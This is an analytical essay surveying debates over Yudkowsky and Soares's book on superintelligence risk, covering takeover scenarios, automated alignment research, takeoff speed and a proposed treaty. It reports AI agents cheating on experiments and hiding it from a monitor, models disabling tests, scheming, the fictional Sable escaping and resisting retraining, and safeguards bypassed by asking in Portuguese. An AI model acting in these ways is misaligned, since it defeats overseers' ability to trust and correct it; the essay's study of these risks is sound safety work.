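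As an example, Nanda picked the claim that most of the minds an AI might have would not care about humans. He found this far from obvious for language models, which learn from human writing. He mentioned emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, starts acting like a villain in unrelated conversations. This behavior is worrying, but villainy is a human idea, and the model seems to have learned it along with many others. Nanda was not counting on interpretability, his own field, to save everyone, and joked that it would be suspicious if the interpretability researcher were the only person who thought it would.

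Raymond Arnold, who defended the book's title on LessWrong, replied that Nanda was reacting to how confident Yudkowsky and Soares sounded, not to the steps of their argument. He pointed out that they argue for the claim about AI minds, at least briefly, rather than assume it. This is fair, but an argument with several uncertain steps can't easily justify 98% confidence. If it needs four independent steps, each must be about 99.5% likely. Mowshowitz answered this kind of arithmetic in a reply to another reviewer, who put the risk at 10–20%. He argued that breaking one dangerous chain of events doesn't make people safe if other chains lead to the same disaster. So how well the multiplication applies depends on how many separate routes to disaster there are. Even so, Mowshowitz agreed that Yudkowsky and Soares were overconfident.

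### Whether everyone would literally die

In a footnote, Shlegeris gave his two main problems with the qualified thesis: an AI takeover could leave some people alive, and the arguments for extreme misalignment are much stronger for a vastly superhuman AI than for one that only just counts as superintelligent. He expected a takeover by a vastly superhuman AI to kill fewer people than one by an AI barely able to take over, because the weaker AI might have to kill people to get what they had, even if it would prefer not to.

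Greenblatt put the chance that a takeover would kill literally every human at about 30%. He expected a takeover to kill most people on average, either directly or through the industrial expansion that followed. But he thought some people would remain alive, in the ordinary sense, in most cases where AIs took over. Keeping a few people in shelters would use very little of a planet's resources, so an AI that controlled those resources would need only a slight reason to do it. It might care about people a little. It might also expect to trade with distant civilisations that wanted humans kept alive, and some people extend this argument to bargains with civilisations the AI could never contact.

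Soares thought survival was less likely than Greenblatt did, and he also counted more outcomes as death. He was happy to tell a general audience that humanity would have died if an AI turned people into something that was to humans what dogs are to wolves, or if it kept digital copies of people and sold them to aliens. Greenblatt didn't think definitions explained much of their disagreement. He was willing to count forced uploading as death, and he thought keeping physical humans alive would take at most about a thousand times more resources than keeping copies, which is still very little for an AI.

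Arnold accepted that an AI might be slightly nice but didn't think that would be enough. Leaving the Earth habitable would slow the AI's expansion into space, and it could lose many galaxies' worth of resources as a result, so it would have to care about humans quite a lot. He put a 60% chance on everyone dying if someone built superintelligence and an 80% chance on some catastrophe that humanity could not recover from.

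The dispute matters less than its length on LessWrong suggests. Greenblatt said it had little bearing on what anyone should do, because a takeover that most people survived would still destroy most of the value of the future. He raised it because he thought advocates shouldn't use weak arguments. His 30% estimate is a real objection to "everyone" in the title, but not a reason to build superintelligence.

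### Using weaker AIs to align stronger ones

Greenblatt disagreed with the book mainly over whether earlier AIs could help align later ones. He expects superintelligence, meaning systems qualitatively much smarter than the best human experts, to arrive only after companies have had huge numbers of weaker AIs to put to work. Aligning an AI just capable enough to replace human safety researchers seems far easier to him than aligning a superintelligence directly. If people managed that, those AIs could align slightly stronger ones, which could align the next, and so on, without anyone needing a general solution at the beginning.

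He doubted this would go smoothly. In the comments on Shlegeris's review, he guessed that the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI would be about 50% if AI advanced at its default speed and companies spent around 5% of their effort on well-chosen alignment work, beyond what they would do for commercial reasons. He was hopeful partly because a shortage of compute might keep progress fairly slow. He also thought companies might spend more on safety once they had very capable AIs to advise them.

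Oliver Habryka doubted that anyone could get so much alignment research out of AIs without slowing down first, and Greenblatt replied with a rough calculation. He assumed that in late 2030, five years after he was writing, companies would have an AI good enough to take over safety research. AI would speed up the research little in the first three years, then make it 2.5 times faster in the fourth and four times faster in the fifth, for a total of about nine and a half years' worth of progress.

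He then asked whether people could trust that AI. He thought there was a 40% chance that it would be scheming, meaning that it would hide its real aims and work against its makers, if nobody tried to prevent this, and about a 25% chance with the safety work he expected companies to do. Even if the AI was honest, he thought there was a 60% chance that it would have poor judgement or that companies would fail to hand over the work properly. That leaves a 0.75 × 0.4 = 30% chance of getting through this stage. He thought this chance would be about 75% if companies chose their safety work much better.

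The trustworthy AIs would then have to keep up while the company devoted the other 95% of its resources to making AI more capable. Greenblatt guessed that they would need the equivalent of 20 years of work by more than 100,000 copies, which would take half a year at 40 times human speed. He thought it 65% likely that AI would have become dangerously stronger by then, meaning three standard deviations above the AIs that took over the research. But the AIs doing the safety work would also be improving and speeding up, so he thought they might need only about two and a half weeks, and he gave them roughly an 80% chance of succeeding.

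Multiplying the probabilities for each stage gives Greenblatt a 24% chance of avoiding takeover with the safety work he expected (0.3 × 0.8), and 60% with much better work (0.75 × 0.8). His 50% guess falls between the two. He called the model oversimplified and later decided that his 60% figure for failures of judgement and handover was too pessimistic, but didn't settle on another. He also said that working through examples had made the situation look worse than he had thought. The calculation is more useful for showing that his hope depends on companies spending their safety budget well, and on alignment improving at least as fast as capability when both get more labour.

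### The replies

Habryka argued that every remotely realistic account he had heard of things going well involved people coordinating to hold off on superintelligence for quite a while. In the same thread, Greenblatt described a scenario in which the American government and the leading companies gain several more years to work on safety. They would bring AI up to the level of top human experts while keeping it contained, and use its labour to make scheming less likely. They would gradually relax the restrictions as the evidence improved, and then hand the work over to the AI.

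Habryka said that several years is quite a while. Greenblatt agreed that, if so, their views were closer than they had seemed, though he was imagining about two years and thought things could also go fine with little or no extra time. Both put the chance of getting even a one-year lead to use for safety at around 25%, but they disagreed about how to use it. Habryka thought sensible human-level AIs would first help stop anybody from building something much smarter. Greenblatt suspected that a ten-year delay might be much harder to achieve than a two-year one, and that aligning somewhat stronger AIs might be the easier task.

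Habryka also noticed that Greenblatt's figure for the amount of labour kept changing. Greenblatt had earlier spoken of a million AIs working for 100 years each, but his calculation used 100,000 working for 20, which is a fiftieth as much. Habryka found the smaller figure easier to believe. Greenblatt replied that the million AIs were only an example of something that clearly wouldn't count as today's understanding, and that a factor of 50 was within his margin of error. An estimate with a margin of error that wide can't settle which of them is right.

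Soares doubted that any amount of the labour would add up to a solution. A lot of weak work might never produce the necessary insight, people might find problems without being able to fix them, and they might not recognise the right approach if an AI offered it. He also repeated the book's point that any plan has to keep working in the move from AIs that can't take over to the first one that can. A commenter on Shlegeris's review compared the plan to going from alchemy to landing on the moon at the first attempt, in about three years. The commenter found the plan only moderately crazy, but thought it should worry anyone who heard about it.

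Arnold added that alignment is an especially bad subject to hand over to AI. There is little good training data, since researchers can't reliably tell which human work has been useful. An AI that can do months of original research has to set its own subgoals and keep finding ways around obstacles, which makes it hard to control. While it studies how to align its successors, it is also learning how to build smarter ones.

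Another researcher in the discussion thought Greenblatt was too pessimistic about AIs' judgement. This researcher argued that companies will also need AIs with good judgement on hard-to-check questions to improve capabilities, so they will have a commercial reason to produce them. Greenblatt answered that capability research gets clearer feedback. Researchers can test whether a new training method raises a model's scores, but a scheming model will try to hide its scheming from their tests.

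### What automated researchers could do by 2026

Experiments published in 2026 bear on Soares's first and last doubts, whether AI labour adds up and whether anyone can recognise good work. In Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, nine copies of Claude worked on one problem where methods were easy to score. A score of 1.0 meant that a method did as well as training on correct labels. The copies reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

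*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the approach to ten alignment failures. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one H200 chip. The agents shared their results and continued for up to 48 hours. They could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on the test questions.

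Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. On every benchmark, the score for a method was

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score),

so a method that raised a model from 0.4 to 0.7 closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any one of them is zero. They therefore couldn't succeed by improving one benchmark and ignoring the others. The best results, from the first version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, varied a great deal:

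| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's real goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it privately knows is false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it reads | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
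| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information wrongly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The leading methods also beat the untrained model on all ten failures in a benchmark the agents never saw. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly held up when tested with Petri, a tool in which another AI makes up new conversations to provoke the bad behaviour.

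For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison was lopsided, because the researchers submitted about four ideas per failure and couldn't revise them, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. In a fairer test of human guidance, 30 new runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 that chose their own direction.

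The side effects were larger than the headline suggests. Chen and colleagues excluded any method that clearly damaged a model's general ability, but their samples were so small that a method could cause a drop of about 11 to 13 points and still pass. In an appendix to the blog version, they report that instruction-following got worse in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

Another trial came close to the first link in Greenblatt's chain, with a weaker AI quickly doing much of the measurable alignment work on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet had produced a set of about 2,400 examples that brought the early model's score to 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures. The released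 Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

But people had chosen the failures and the tests. An agent can make 150 attempts at reducing deception because a benchmark shows within the hour whether each one worked, and no such benchmark exists for whether a superintelligence would be safe. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. Other researchers have argued that the people checking an AI's work in such research could miss its mistakes. Chen and colleagues also expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability once the failures that matter take days of work to show up. That would weaken the part of Greenblatt's calculation in which safety research keeps pace.

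The agents also cheated. A monitor caught 39 cases in 1,601 attempts. In 26, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it imitated a benchmark's format while trying to hide this from the monitor, and in eight it tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. A few cases involved more than one of these. None affected the reported results. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined one could tamper with the scoring. Greenblatt's plan needs researchers that either won't do this or can't do it undetected.

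The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had already suggested how easy research could help with hard research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), he proposed that AIs capable of running experiments could test and improve the methods people use to judge AI work, including methods for detecting scheming. This would help people check more ambitious ideas. Someone would still have to decide which of those ideas were worth the effort, and AIs were not yet very good at that.

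In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between pairs of AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only strong preferences, where a researcher's scores for the two proposals differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. They estimated that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Most others performed at about chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

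With 92 pairs, guessing has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so even 60% is only about two standard errors above chance. Fable 5 did better, scoring 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough time and resources to form a considered opinion.

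The human results also give some support to Soares. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time. Discussing them and keeping only strong opinions raised this to 68%, and the 77% came from dropping the close calls. If experts agree so little on ordinary proposals, they may well struggle to recognise a correct solution to a problem nobody has solved. Experts can also agree and be wrong, so a model with better judgement than theirs would sometimes lose marks for disagreeing with them.

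*IdeaTaste*, a much larger study published in November 2026, tested the ideas AIs come up with themselves. It gave six models the literature in four research areas up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with the papers that people published in 2026. The models often picked similar topics but seldom found the concrete approaches that people pursued. Expert reviewers, who didn't know which proposals came from AI, marked the AI proposals down most on their chances of success. Proposals that resembled no human paper did worst. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes AIs will supply the idea that alignment researchers have missed. Soares's first doubt was whether weak labour could ever produce such an idea.

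## The Asterisk review and whether the argument needs a sudden jump

Shlegeris gave up the simplest argument for the book's title as he changed his mind about fast takeoff. Collier argued in *More Was Possible*, her September 2025 review for *Asterisk*, that Yudkowsky and Soares's case still depended on a fast takeoff, which they had barely defended. She said she seriously worried about superintelligence herself, and she didn't predict whether the book would persuade the general public. She found the book easier to read than Yudkowsky's earlier work but less coherent, and advised newcomers to read his old blog posts instead.

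### Old conclusions and new systems

Collier complained that Yudkowsky's views had not changed even though AI had changed completely since he formed them. Yudkowsky set out most of the book's story online between 2005 and 2008, when he expected programmers to write an AI by hand. For years he was very sceptical of neural networks, which he has since admitted was a mistake. In the book, he and Soares argue that AIs will have alien values because developers grow them. Collier pointed out that in 2006 Yudkowsky already expected alien values from hand-crafted AIs. As she remembered it, his reason then was that an AI's values would change suddenly while it was improving itself. On that reasoning, it hardly matters how developers built the weaker system it started from.

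In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Max Harms of MIRI (2025) remembered the old argument differently. He wrote that the main problem had always been that nobody knew how to write down the right values, or a procedure that would arrive at them. If he is right, the conclusion's survival isn't suspicious, because growing an AI doesn't solve that problem either. But an argument that applies to any kind of AI can't get much support from the details of current AIs.

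Collier thought the book used those details only when they helped its case, and called its thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". One of her examples was Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that turned on a New York Times reporter. Yudkowsky and Soares present Sydney as an AI that grew into a strange shape. Collier replied that Sydney had behaved like a jealous ex-girlfriend, which is not very alien, and that models learn from human writing. She added that developers had largely fixed the problem. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, yet open hostility like Sydney's was extremely rare. She agreed that the same fixes might not work on much more capable systems, but thought the book should have mentioned them.

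Harms listed more recent failures, including a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler" and coding models that quietly disabled tests. He offered to bet that alignment researchers would not call the problem solved for current models. A commenter objected that Collier had said only that existing techniques worked reasonably well against one sort of behaviour, and Harms admitted that his anger had turned into snark.

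A MIRI researcher made a better objection in the comments. Collier had written that it is easy to understand why chatbots flatter people, since flattery keeps users engaged and makes money. The researcher cited a 2023 experiment by Sharma and colleagues on a similar idea, that models learn flattery from training on human approval. If that were the whole explanation, flattery should increase as a model is optimised harder for approval. But only one of three kinds of flattery increased in one test, and two of three in another. The model was also quite sycophantic before this stage of training began. So the cause is less certain than Collier suggested. But if nobody knows why current models misbehave, their misbehaviour is also poor evidence that their motives are alien.

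### From gradual progress to more than one try

Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity "only gets one shot at the real test", and they expect it to fail partly for that reason. Collier thought they were relying on an unstated claim that current AIs are too different from superintelligence to teach anyone anything useful about it. She wrote that if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, "it follows that we'll have more than one shot at the goal". She didn't spell out the steps, but they seem to be these:

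1. If AI improves continuously, each new system is a lot like the one before it.
2. Developers can therefore learn from the failures of systems too weak to take over.
3. By the time a system can take over, they will have practised on nearly the same problem.
4. So they have more than one try.

Collier's evidence for continuity was that AI had followed fairly predictable scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it. Yudkowsky had once predicted that AIs would spend almost no time between the intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but by 2025 they had spent years there. Collier thought most safety researchers expected this kind of continuity, since otherwise they would have little reason to study current models.

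She also thought the case for the book's policy depended on this dispute. Limits as strict as eight chips made sense to her only if the danger came from a single AI that no other system could monitor or counter, and that could improve its own code until it needed little hardware.

### Harms's reply

Harms said the book did not need an intelligence explosion, the runaway process in which AIs build ever better AIs. Yudkowsky thinks one is fairly likely, but he and Soares deliberately left it out of Sable's takeover. The argument also does not depend on there being only one AI, since they write that they could have told a story with thousands.

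Harms also objected that Collier seemed to treat continuous progress as slow progress. His example was *AI 2027*, in which a group of forecasters extended existing trends and arrived at an intelligence explosion within a few years. Collier had cited the same scenario as giving people plenty of chances to notice the danger. Harms replied that Sable's makers also get chances but don't make enough use of them.

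Harms then turned to her claim about current research. He guessed that Yudkowsky would call the research insufficient, but did not think Yudkowsky considered it irrelevant. People can learn a great deal about a problem and still be nowhere near solving it. Harms thought a long period of work with weaker AIs would help, and he wanted governments to slow development partly for that reason. But he denied that this period would give anyone a second try. He argued that aligning a weaker AI is a related and probably easier task, so failing at it doesn't give anybody experience with an AI strong enough to take over the world.

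To explain this, Harms imagined an asteroid spotted so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. Engineers would have a lot of relevant knowledge from building earlier spacecraft, but if the attempt failed, everyone would die and they could not try again.

This is a good answer to the last step of Collier's argument, where her wording blurred the difference between practice and a second try. But she could accept the correction and keep most of her point, because a single attempt is not hopeless if people have prepared well for it. Engineers could rehearse on harmless asteroids of about the same size, and the same physics would apply to the dangerous one. After twenty successful rehearsals, most people would be fairly confident about the real attempt.

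Rehearsals with AI may be less informative than rehearsals with asteroids. An asteroid moves the same way whether or not it can hit the Earth, while an AI may behave well only until it is strong enough to take over. Harms noted that an AI too weak to take over has little reason to think about doing so, so the first dangerous model might also be the first to scheme seriously. He found this hard to judge and said the first dangerous model might equally be very similar to current ones. The timing also differs, because the asteroid arrives on a fixed date, but people decide when to build superintelligence and could delay it until they have practised more. MIRI would readily accept this difference, since it wants them to wait.

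### What Collier withdrew and what she kept

Collier agreed in the comments that she should have been more careful to distinguish between an intelligence explosion, a fast takeoff and other kinds of discontinuity. She had chosen the most extreme version, which was not accurate. Her published review now says "fast takeoff" where the version Harms quoted had "an intelligence explosion". It also mentions Yudkowsky's reply that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff either, which she disputes.

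She still thought the book's argument needed "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first dangerous AI and earlier ones. In her view, gradual progress did not guarantee safety but gave people a decent chance, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares had set out to show that they had none. She would have agreed with a book that called the chance of everyone dying unacceptably high.

Much of the thread that followed was about whether Sable is a sudden jump. In the story, Galvanic's engineers set Sable to think for sixteen hours overnight, and it works out how to escape. Collier said it wakes up with new desires and abilities. Another commenter quoted the book's statement that models had been thinking about how to avoid retraining since 2024. The commenter also pointed out that human engineers had given Sable its "neuralese", a way of reasoning in lists of numbers rather than words, and compared the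 technical advances behind Sable to those between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Collier accepted the correction about neuralese, but replied that Sable goes on to develop new concepts its makers can't read, and that it deliberately changes itself during training, which no earlier model in the book can do. The commenter conceded that this last ability was new.

Earlier in the thread, Collier had asked the book's defenders why the lessons from existing models wouldn't help contain Sable if it only does more of what those models do. Yudkowsky and Soares answer this in the story, in passages quoted in the thread. Companies trained early chatbots in English to refuse requests for drug recipes, and in 2024 users could still get round the training by asking in Portuguese. An alarm that goes off when an AI thinks about gods throwing lightning may not go off when it thinks about electricity. In both cases, an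 ability grows smoothly but the safeguard stops working at some point.

This mechanism is reasonable and doesn't require a jump in intelligence. It shows how a safeguard could fail, but not that every safeguard must. Collier objected that the book reaches the stronger claim by calling AI's capabilities "deep" and the methods for controlling them "shallow". She wanted to know how anyone could tell a deep solution from a shallow one. She also thought developers had fixed most past failures once they tried. A commenter replied that several companies had been unable to stop their models from cheating on tasks in time for release, and had knowingly released them anyway. Collier thought the companies could have solved the problem if they had given it priority.

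In his next comment, Harms agreed that the book "fails to provide an argument that it's certain" that everyone will die. He also rejected the defence that the book only claims present techniques would fail, because what matters is how good the techniques are when someone builds superintelligence. Shlegeris had said much the same about the qualified thesis. Harms thought the book should persuade readers that superintelligence was extremely dangerous, but said he'd be surprised if anyone became as confident as Yudkowsky from reading it.

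### Speed, learning and survival

Collier and Harms discussed three questions together: how fast AI improves, whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to dangerous ones, and whether people could survive a failure. The answers can vary independently. AI could improve quickly while each model remained much like the last, so that lessons carried over well. It could also improve slowly while hiding its aims, as Yudkowsky suggested in 2021, and people would then learn little from the extra years about what it would do once it could win.

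Some made-up numbers show how these fit together. Suppose the first AI able to take over would have a 90% chance of doing so if developers had no practice, and that developers learn enough from each earlier generation of AI to remove a tenth of the remaining risk. After *n* generations the risk is 0.9 × 0.9ⁿ, which is about 53% after five generations and 11% after twenty. If each generation removes only a hundredth of the remaining risk, the risk is still about 74% after twenty. There is only one try, in Harms's sense, in all three cases. Faster progress may leave people with fewer generations to learn from, or less time to study each one. How much each generation reduces the risk also depends on how well its lessons carry over.

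Christiano had already made this distinction. A commenter quoted him as saying that Yudkowsky often moves between claiming that people must get alignment right on the first "critical" try and claiming that they can't learn anything from failures before it. Christiano accepted the first claim and rejected the second. His position is more defensible than Collier's original wording, and Harms doesn't seem far from it. They probably disagree about how much people could learn in time.

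Collier also challenged the idea that there must be a critical try. She agreed that a misaligned AI able to take over the world could by definition do so, but said not every misaligned superintelligence would be able to. Taking over might require biological engineering, for example, and biologists had told her this would take many slow experiments however clever the AI was. She expected a wide range of systems better than human experts but unable to defeat humanity alone, and thought the outcome would depend on how people and other AIs responded.

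Another commenter took this further and denied that there would ever be a single system that people had to get right. They compared AI to genetically enhanced humans, who might gradually take over companies and governments without anyone being able to point to the first superhuman. If AIs gained power like that, people could release imperfect ones, see what went wrong and fix it. One reply was that people could lose control well before anybody noticed. Much of the stock market's value already depended on AI, which gave people a reason not to stop it, and that reason would probably be stronger in five years.

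A gradual transition could also make things harder by producing many critical tries. If thirty systems in a row each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster nobody can undo, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. So the optimistic version requires both that no single AI is decisive and that people can recover from each failure, including the ones near the end, when AIs already run much of the world.

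### How fast AI was improving in 2026

When Collier wrote her review, she could point to several years of fairly steady progress. By late 2026 the record looked less steady. On November 22, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published measurements of how well OpenAI's models predict text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of their training. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted AI companies to use the measure in setting shared safety limits. The usual form is log-perplexity,

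−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*(correct token),

where *N* is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, and *p* is the probability the model gave to the one that actually came next. Lower is better.

Two days later, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, analysed the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The analysis covered 13 models since GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had tested on unseen text from its own codebase. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times faster. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability the models assigned to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before February 2026 and about 17% a year afterwards.

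These figures bear on only one of the three questions, speed, and measure only part of it. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the score hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's models improved a great deal through later training.

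The bend in the curve may also have an ordinary cause. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of delayed research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. That would produce a burst of progress without a runaway process. Two broader indexes of AI capability showed no such bend. According to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish technology site Techkoll, METR staff were still trying to explain why. They suggested that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

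There is better evidence that AI was speeding up its own development. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. They concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because of AI, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's estimate is rough, though. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

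The cause is less certain than the speed-up. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In a November post to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun two years earlier, nostalgebraist (2024) noted that OpenAI's progress had roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Each company had sped up once, and nostalgebraist suspected that Anthropic had just benefited from reasoning training later.

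In *Updates from METR report*, Forethought researcher Davidson (2026) took METR's findings as moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion. He noted that Anthropic's progress had sped up although growth in its training compute had not, so extra research labour seems to help even without faster growth in hardware. But a shortage of compute could limit progress to several times the current pace, and he thought it "could still go either way".

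A doubling of speed is much less than an overnight jump from harmless to unstoppable, but it supports Harms's point that progress can be continuous without being slow. It also weakens Collier's appeal to predictable trends. If safety researchers would have had six years to learn from weaker systems at the old pace, they would have three at the new one, unless their own work sped up as much. They also couldn't tell from a smooth curve which model would be the first dangerous one. When OpenAI published its data, Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

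## Objections to the treaty and the replies

If nobody can tell in advance which model will be the first dangerous one, the cautious choice is to stop well before it. Many people who accepted this argument still disliked the treaty. Even Mowshowitz, one of the book's warmest reviewers, called it an extreme demand that he didn't endorse, though he thought Yudkowsky and Soares were right to ask for what they believed was necessary.

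### What MacAskill meant

Much of the argument concerned one short paragraph in the review that MacAskill posted on X. In it, he quoted the book's demand that governments everywhere make it illegal for companies to "charge ahead in developing artificial intelligence as they've been doing". He wrote that the proposal was "extremely unlikely to happen", that it could do harm if governments implemented it poorly, and that it distracted from technical and policy work people could already be doing.

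Rob Bensinger of MIRI took this literally. Almost any serious restriction would stop companies from continuing as they had been, so he concluded that MacAskill rejected nearly all of them, including government monitoring of compute. He wrote that MacAskill was "more or less calling on governments to sit back and let it happen". MacAskill had also written hopefully about using each generation of AI to align the next, which sounded to Bensinger like a plan to reach superintelligence as fast as possible.

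Habryka agreed that the sentence was wrong as written and implied "a kind of crazy worldview", but he thought MacAskill almost certainly meant something narrower. He read MacAskill as objecting to an immediate worldwide ban that used crude tools such as a limit of eight chips. He guessed that MacAskill would support compute monitoring, rules that made it possible to slow down, and perhaps pauses under certain conditions. Habryka still disliked the paragraph, because the book discusses such measures too and MacAskill had dismissed them.

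MacAskill agreed that he had worded the sentence poorly in the ways Habryka described. He said he definitely didn't think compute monitoring was a bad idea, since he was glad for society to have "more options and levers". He also repeated Shlegeris's line from the same discussion that it would be extremely valuable to have the option to slow AI down in future.

That puts MacAskill close to the book's fallback, in which governments that won't stop yet prepare to stop later, though he still objected to stopping now.

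### Whether governments would agree

Yudkowsky and Soares think governments could agree to a halt because it would be in every leader's interest. Peter Wildeford, whom Harms quotes in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, summarised their argument that any leader in China, Russia or the United States has an interest in not dying along with their family, and that the same shared interest has so far prevented a nuclear war.

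Nuclear arms control is a weaker precedent for the treaty than it looks. Cold War leaders didn't need an argument to see that a hydrogen bomb could destroy a city, because they had watched the tests. Arms control also let the main powers keep thousands of weapons, whereas the book's treaty would require the leading countries to give up something they don't have yet but expect to have soon and think will be enormously valuable.

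Some made-up numbers show how much depends on what leaders believe. Suppose two countries can each halt or race. A leader values a joint halt at 60, winning the race at 100 and losing it at 20. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 60 on average. But whenever anyone races, there is a probability *p* that the result kills everybody, which is worth nothing. The leader's expected values are then:

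| Leader's estimate of *p* | Both halt | Race while the rival halts | Halt while the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 90 | 18 | 54 |
| 50% | 60 | 50 | 10 | 30 |
| 98% | 60 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

A leader who puts the danger at 10% does better by racing, whether or not the rival halts. Above 40%, the leader would rather halt, but only if the rival halts too. Leaders could therefore want a treaty without being as certain as Yudkowsky, but they would have to be much more worried than the many experts who say 10%. They would also need good evidence that the other side had stopped. The inspections in MIRI's November draft could provide that evidence, but they can't raise leaders' estimates of the danger.

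Kelsey Piper doubted that the world would become worried enough in time. In her review for The Argument, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, she wrote that she wasn't optimistic that people would turn away from the wealth AI promises without proof that superintelligence was possible, close and impossible to control. Waiting for proof would be too dangerous if a company might stumble into superintelligence overnight, but she thought the claim that this could happen was the weakest part of the book's argument. She also noted that the United States was failing to keep its advanced chips from being sold to China. She was talking about plans to contain an AI, but the failure is at least as bad a sign for a treaty that depends on knowing where the chips are.

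However, Piper cited a Pew survey in which 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and only 10% were more excited than concerned. That could make it easier for a politician to support restrictions, though concern about AI falls far short of support for this treaty.

Mowshowitz answered MacAskill's doubts with "Well, not with that attitude", and said that people who think a treaty is necessary should say so. This is a fair reason to advocate a treaty, but it doesn't make one more likely to be signed. Bensinger wondered whether MacAskill would seriously consider an immediate global shutdown if it looked ten or twenty times more achievable. Shlegeris didn't know whether MacAskill would want the treaty if someone could enact it by magic, and thought the question itself was unclear.

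A treaty that appeared overnight in 2025 would bind governments that didn't believe in it, and they would probably cheat. If governments signed because they had become convinced of the danger, they would already be behaving differently in other ways. Shlegeris said in the comments on *I enjoyed most of IABIED* that if the typical person shared his beliefs, the world would handle AI extremely differently, though he wasn't sure its policy would be "pause now".

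Doubts about political will apply to any worldwide halt, and redrafting the treaty can't do much about them. The slower route that Scher and colleagues sketched at least gives governments steps to take while they are only moderately worried.

### If the halt is partial or ends early

MacAskill gave the example of a harmful halt that stopped the leading developers while others caught up. If development then resumed before anyone had solved alignment, more developers would be competing, and it would be more likely that at least one of them was careless. For example, if each developer independently has a 90% chance of being careful enough, the chance that all of them are is 73% with three developers and 35% with ten.

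The obvious reply is that the book calls for a halt "all over the Earth", so the laggards would have to stop too. Those outside the treaty would have trouble getting hardware, since so few companies can make advanced chips. But MacAskill was describing a badly implemented halt, and Shlegeris took him to be worried about bans that applied unevenly. That would be a problem with an American law that stopped only American companies, but much less so with a treaty that both the United States and China signed.

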